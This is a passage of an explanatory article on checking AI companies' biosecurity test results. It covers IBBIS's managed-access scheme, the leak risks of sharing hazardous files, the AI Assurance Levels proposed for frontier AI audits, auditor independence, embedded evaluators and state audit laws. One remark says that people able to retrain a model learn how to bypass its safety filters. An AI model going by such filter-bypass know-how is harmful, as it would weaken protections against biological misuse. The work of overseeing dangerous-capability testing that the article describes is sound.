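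Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. Alexanian said the committee generally expects to grant access unless it finds a reason to refuse. Applicants need a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Rejected applicants get a list of the reasons and can dispute them.

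Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement's provisions for releasing material once the risk subsides and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. OpenAI's supplier terms, by contrast, contain no date or procedure for releasing a result from a model that OpenAI never launches. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. IBBIS also holds the supplementary data for Wittmann and Wheeler's 2026 follow-up, so the scheme now covers more than the paper it was designed for.

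Managed access can also apply to software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the controls on a biological AI tool to its risk, and sets out criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate. Managed access also lets the provider oversee how people use the tool, which is impossible once anyone can download it.

A developer could deposit the transcripts from a chatbot test in much the same way. Outside virologists could then judge whether the model's advice was correct, which is what Kevin Esvelt and the AI companies disagreed about in the New York Times. But with only transcripts, they couldn't ask a helpful-only model follow-up questions unless the developer gave them access to it. Approved scientists can rerun the code from the Microsoft team's study because the team used public design tools.

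### Insiders at the gate

IBBIS employs one of the study's authors, and Microsoft, that author's main collaborator, endowed the scheme. A scientist who wants the data in order to show the paper is wrong has to request it from an organisation with a stake in the paper being right. There is no evidence that IBBIS has turned down a critic, but a journal wouldn't normally let an author's employer choose who may check the paper.

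The preference for recognisable institutions could also exclude capable people. A postdoc between jobs, or a biologist at a small university the committee hasn't heard of, may struggle to qualify. Committees tend to find it easier to trust people they know, or whose colleagues they know.

IBBIS's main safeguard is that it gives reasons for its decisions and lets applicants reply. This is better than the usual practice, where a scientist emails the authors for their data and may never hear back. IBBIS could go further by barring co-authors from decisions about their own study and by publishing how many applications it approves and refuses each year. Allowing appeals to someone outside IBBIS would also help, since a rejected critic may not want to argue her case before the same committee.

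The choice of gatekeeper would matter even more for chatbot tests. If the developer chose the readers, it could give the transcripts to its friends and call them independent reviewers. An outside body would need the developer's permission to hold the material, but the agreement could bar the developer from vetoing individual applicants.

### Leaks

An NDA lets a company sue a reader who leaks a dangerous file, but a lawsuit can't undo the leak. The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. To use invented numbers, if each of 100 readers independently had a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, through carelessness or a hacked computer, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. A scheme that is safe with five readers may therefore not be safe with 100.

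Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but acknowledge the damage could be serious. Someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to bypass them. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

They suggest borrowing protections from other industries. A company can give a tester an account that expires automatically, restrict her to the files she needs, and log everything she opens. The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room on the company's premises. These measures make it harder to steal a file, but they can't stop a virologist from remembering an unusual method. The main protection against that is to show the method only to people who need it, as IBBIS's tiers allow. For example, a reader checking how often a screening tool failed doesn't need the code.

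### The case for auditing

Vetted readers have no duty to look for problems. They may request one dataset for their own project and never ask what else exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving that duty to auditors. Outside experts with secure access to a developer's non-public information would verify its safety claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards.

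Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't tell people how far to trust a developer, even a very open one. Companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details secret, including how they think a biological attack might unfold. Other details mean little without an expert to interpret them. And people are right to be sceptical when a company checks its own work, given how that has turned out in other industries.

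This is a good argument that transparency isn't enough, but it doesn't show that auditing is, because the public would have to trust the auditor instead. Developers could also safely publish much of what was missing from the reports discussed earlier, such as error margins and human experts' scores, but they might treat an audit as a reason to publish less of it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend that, and they think companies should disclose more than they do now.

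Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require more verification and aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

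Charnock and colleagues propose three "access levels", which describe what a tester receives. At AL1, the tester can put questions to the model and gets minimal information about it. At AL2, the tester gets limited views of the model's internal workings and substantial information. At AL3, the tester gets full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information. The information can include the results of the company's own tests, but receiving it doesn't prove that it is complete. The similarly named assurance levels depend on how far auditors check what the company tells them.

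Suppose a developer ran five biological uplift studies and gave the auditors the records of two. An AAL-1 audit could confirm that the developer had reported those two accurately and miss the other three. An AAL-2 audit would have a better chance of finding them, because the auditors would look at how the developer makes safety decisions and might interview the staff who commissioned the studies. Only AAL-4 is meant to find studies that a developer is determined to hide, and nobody can yet perform an audit at that level.

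### What an auditor could say about a biological test

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 60 secret questions about laboratory problems in virology. In March it decides that a score of 70% would be worrying. In April it puts each question to a helpful-only model five times, producing 300 answers, and its graders mark 58% of them correct. It launches the ordinary version in May. An auditor with full access could publish the statements in the left-hand column.

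| Public statement | What the auditor examined | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| The company set the 70% threshold before it ran the test | Dated internal records | The kind of attack the company had in mind |
| It ran the test five times and counted every run | Computer logs | The questions and answers |
| The model it tested differed from the one on sale only in its safeguards | Training and release records | How the company trains its models |
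| Two virologists re-marked 30 answers, chosen at random, and agreed with the company's marks | The answers and the marking rubric | The correct laboratory advice |
| One of the virologists thought the threshold was too high | Her written opinion | The part of her reasoning that describes a hazard |

None of these statements would help anyone grow a virus, and together they rule out several ways a company could mislead people. For example, the company couldn't have moved the threshold after seeing the score, or run the test ten times and reported only the five lowest results.

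The auditor should also disclose how many answers the virologists checked. If they checked a random 30 of the 300 and found no mistakes, the other 270 could still contain some, but by the usual 95% standard there would be no more than 27. If all 27 made the model look weaker than it was, the true score would be 67%, which is still below the threshold, so the check is large enough to support the company's conclusion. If the company had reported 65%, the same 27 mistakes would bring the true score to 74%, and the virologists would need to check more answers before the auditor could sign.

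She could not certify that 70% was the right threshold or that a model scoring 58% was safe. Those are judgements about biology and attackers, and readers learn from the fifth statement that the experts disagreed. An audit that reported only "the company followed its procedure" would omit that disagreement.

Audits could also clear up some existing puzzles, such as the unexplained change in SecureBio's World Class Bio score for GPT-5.5. An auditor with both sets of records could explain the change in one sentence, such as "the later score comes from the released model", without revealing any test questions.

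An alarming result would be harder to handle, because announcing on launch day that the imaginary model had scored 85% and had weak filters could send attackers straight to it. The auditor could delay publication for a fixed period while the company improved the filters. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators got the full text. Directors who had read the full report couldn't later claim they didn't know about the 85% score.

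They would also give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. METR says something close to this happened informally with its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, except that OpenAI had the legal power to go further. An auditor's statement wouldn't mean much unless her contract ruled out that power. The contract should also let her announce that she couldn't finish because the company refused to give her records. Otherwise the public couldn't tell an audit that went badly from one that never happened.

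The statement would also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 might not apply to the version that OpenAI released under the same name in August.

### Who pays the auditor

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who publishes bad news may lose the next contract to a more lenient rival. Financial auditing has the same problem. In response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies.

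Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work on standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. They want a mandatory cooling-off period for people moving between AI companies and auditing firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that already test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know these problems at first hand, though their employers could also gain business if audits became normal.

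Few people are well qualified to judge a model's advice on a dangerous virus, and developers have already consulted some of them. Esvelt, for instance, has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict independence rules, such as a long cooling-off period for past advisers, might leave auditors with nobody who has worked with a particular pathogen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms hire subcontractors or form consortia to get the expertise they lack. An auditor could then have a virologist with past ties to a developer interpret the model's answers, provided that she disclosed those ties and someone else drew the conclusions.

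Another weakness of voluntary audits is that the companies whose biological testing most needs an audit may be the least likely to ask for one. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful companies would bear the cost of audits while careless ones stayed out, leaving the public exposed to the industry's weakest members.

### Embedded evaluators and state laws

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

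An embedded evaluator could fix some of the problems of a one-week test. She could follow a model as it changed, instead of receiving one checkpoint shortly before launch. She might also learn about an uplift study the company started but never published.

But an embedded evaluator would depend on the company for her daily access, and would probably learn so many of its secrets that it would want a very strict NDA. She might also come to see the staff whose work she was checking as colleagues. The two pledges are public promises, not contracts, and their value to the public will depend on the terms. The most important terms would be whether the evaluator may publish a conclusion about risk without the company's approval, and whether she may reveal that it refused to show her something. For biology, it would also matter whether she could use helpful-only models and bring in specialists she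 chose herself. Without these rights, she could still make the company safer by warning its managers, but the public would learn little.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. A legal duty to undergo audits would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting auditors, but they might still pick weak ones. A registry complements that duty by letting the public look up auditors, and it could let a state remove bad ones. But it doesn't give auditors access to anything, and being listed as an AI auditor wouldn't show that someone can judge virology.

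Neither approach would necessarily release a biological result. If the law let the company set the scope of the audit, the auditor might check only that the company had followed its own safety policy, without reading the transcripts. If the full report went only to the company or a regulator, readers would again depend on whatever summary the law required.

### What outsiders still can't repeat

Scientists normally trust a result more when a different group repeats the experiment. An audit is a weaker check because the auditor examines the company's experiment, often with the company's equipment. If the 60 imaginary questions were a poor measure of danger, the auditor could verify every number and the result would still be misleading. The virologist who disliked the threshold might notice the problem, but one or two experts will miss things that a whole field would catch.

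Managed access comes closer to replication because approved scientists can run their own analysis. For a chatbot test, they would need the model as well as the data. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it. A developer could keep the checkpoint and let a few approved teams use it over a secure connection, each with its own questions. This would take money and staff time, and a stored helpful-only model would be a target for theft, but developers already guard such models while testing them.

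Repeating a study also helps keep its results up to date. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another author of the *Science* paper, said in the podcast that he would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old. Scientists with access to IBBIS's code could do much of that work without Microsoft.
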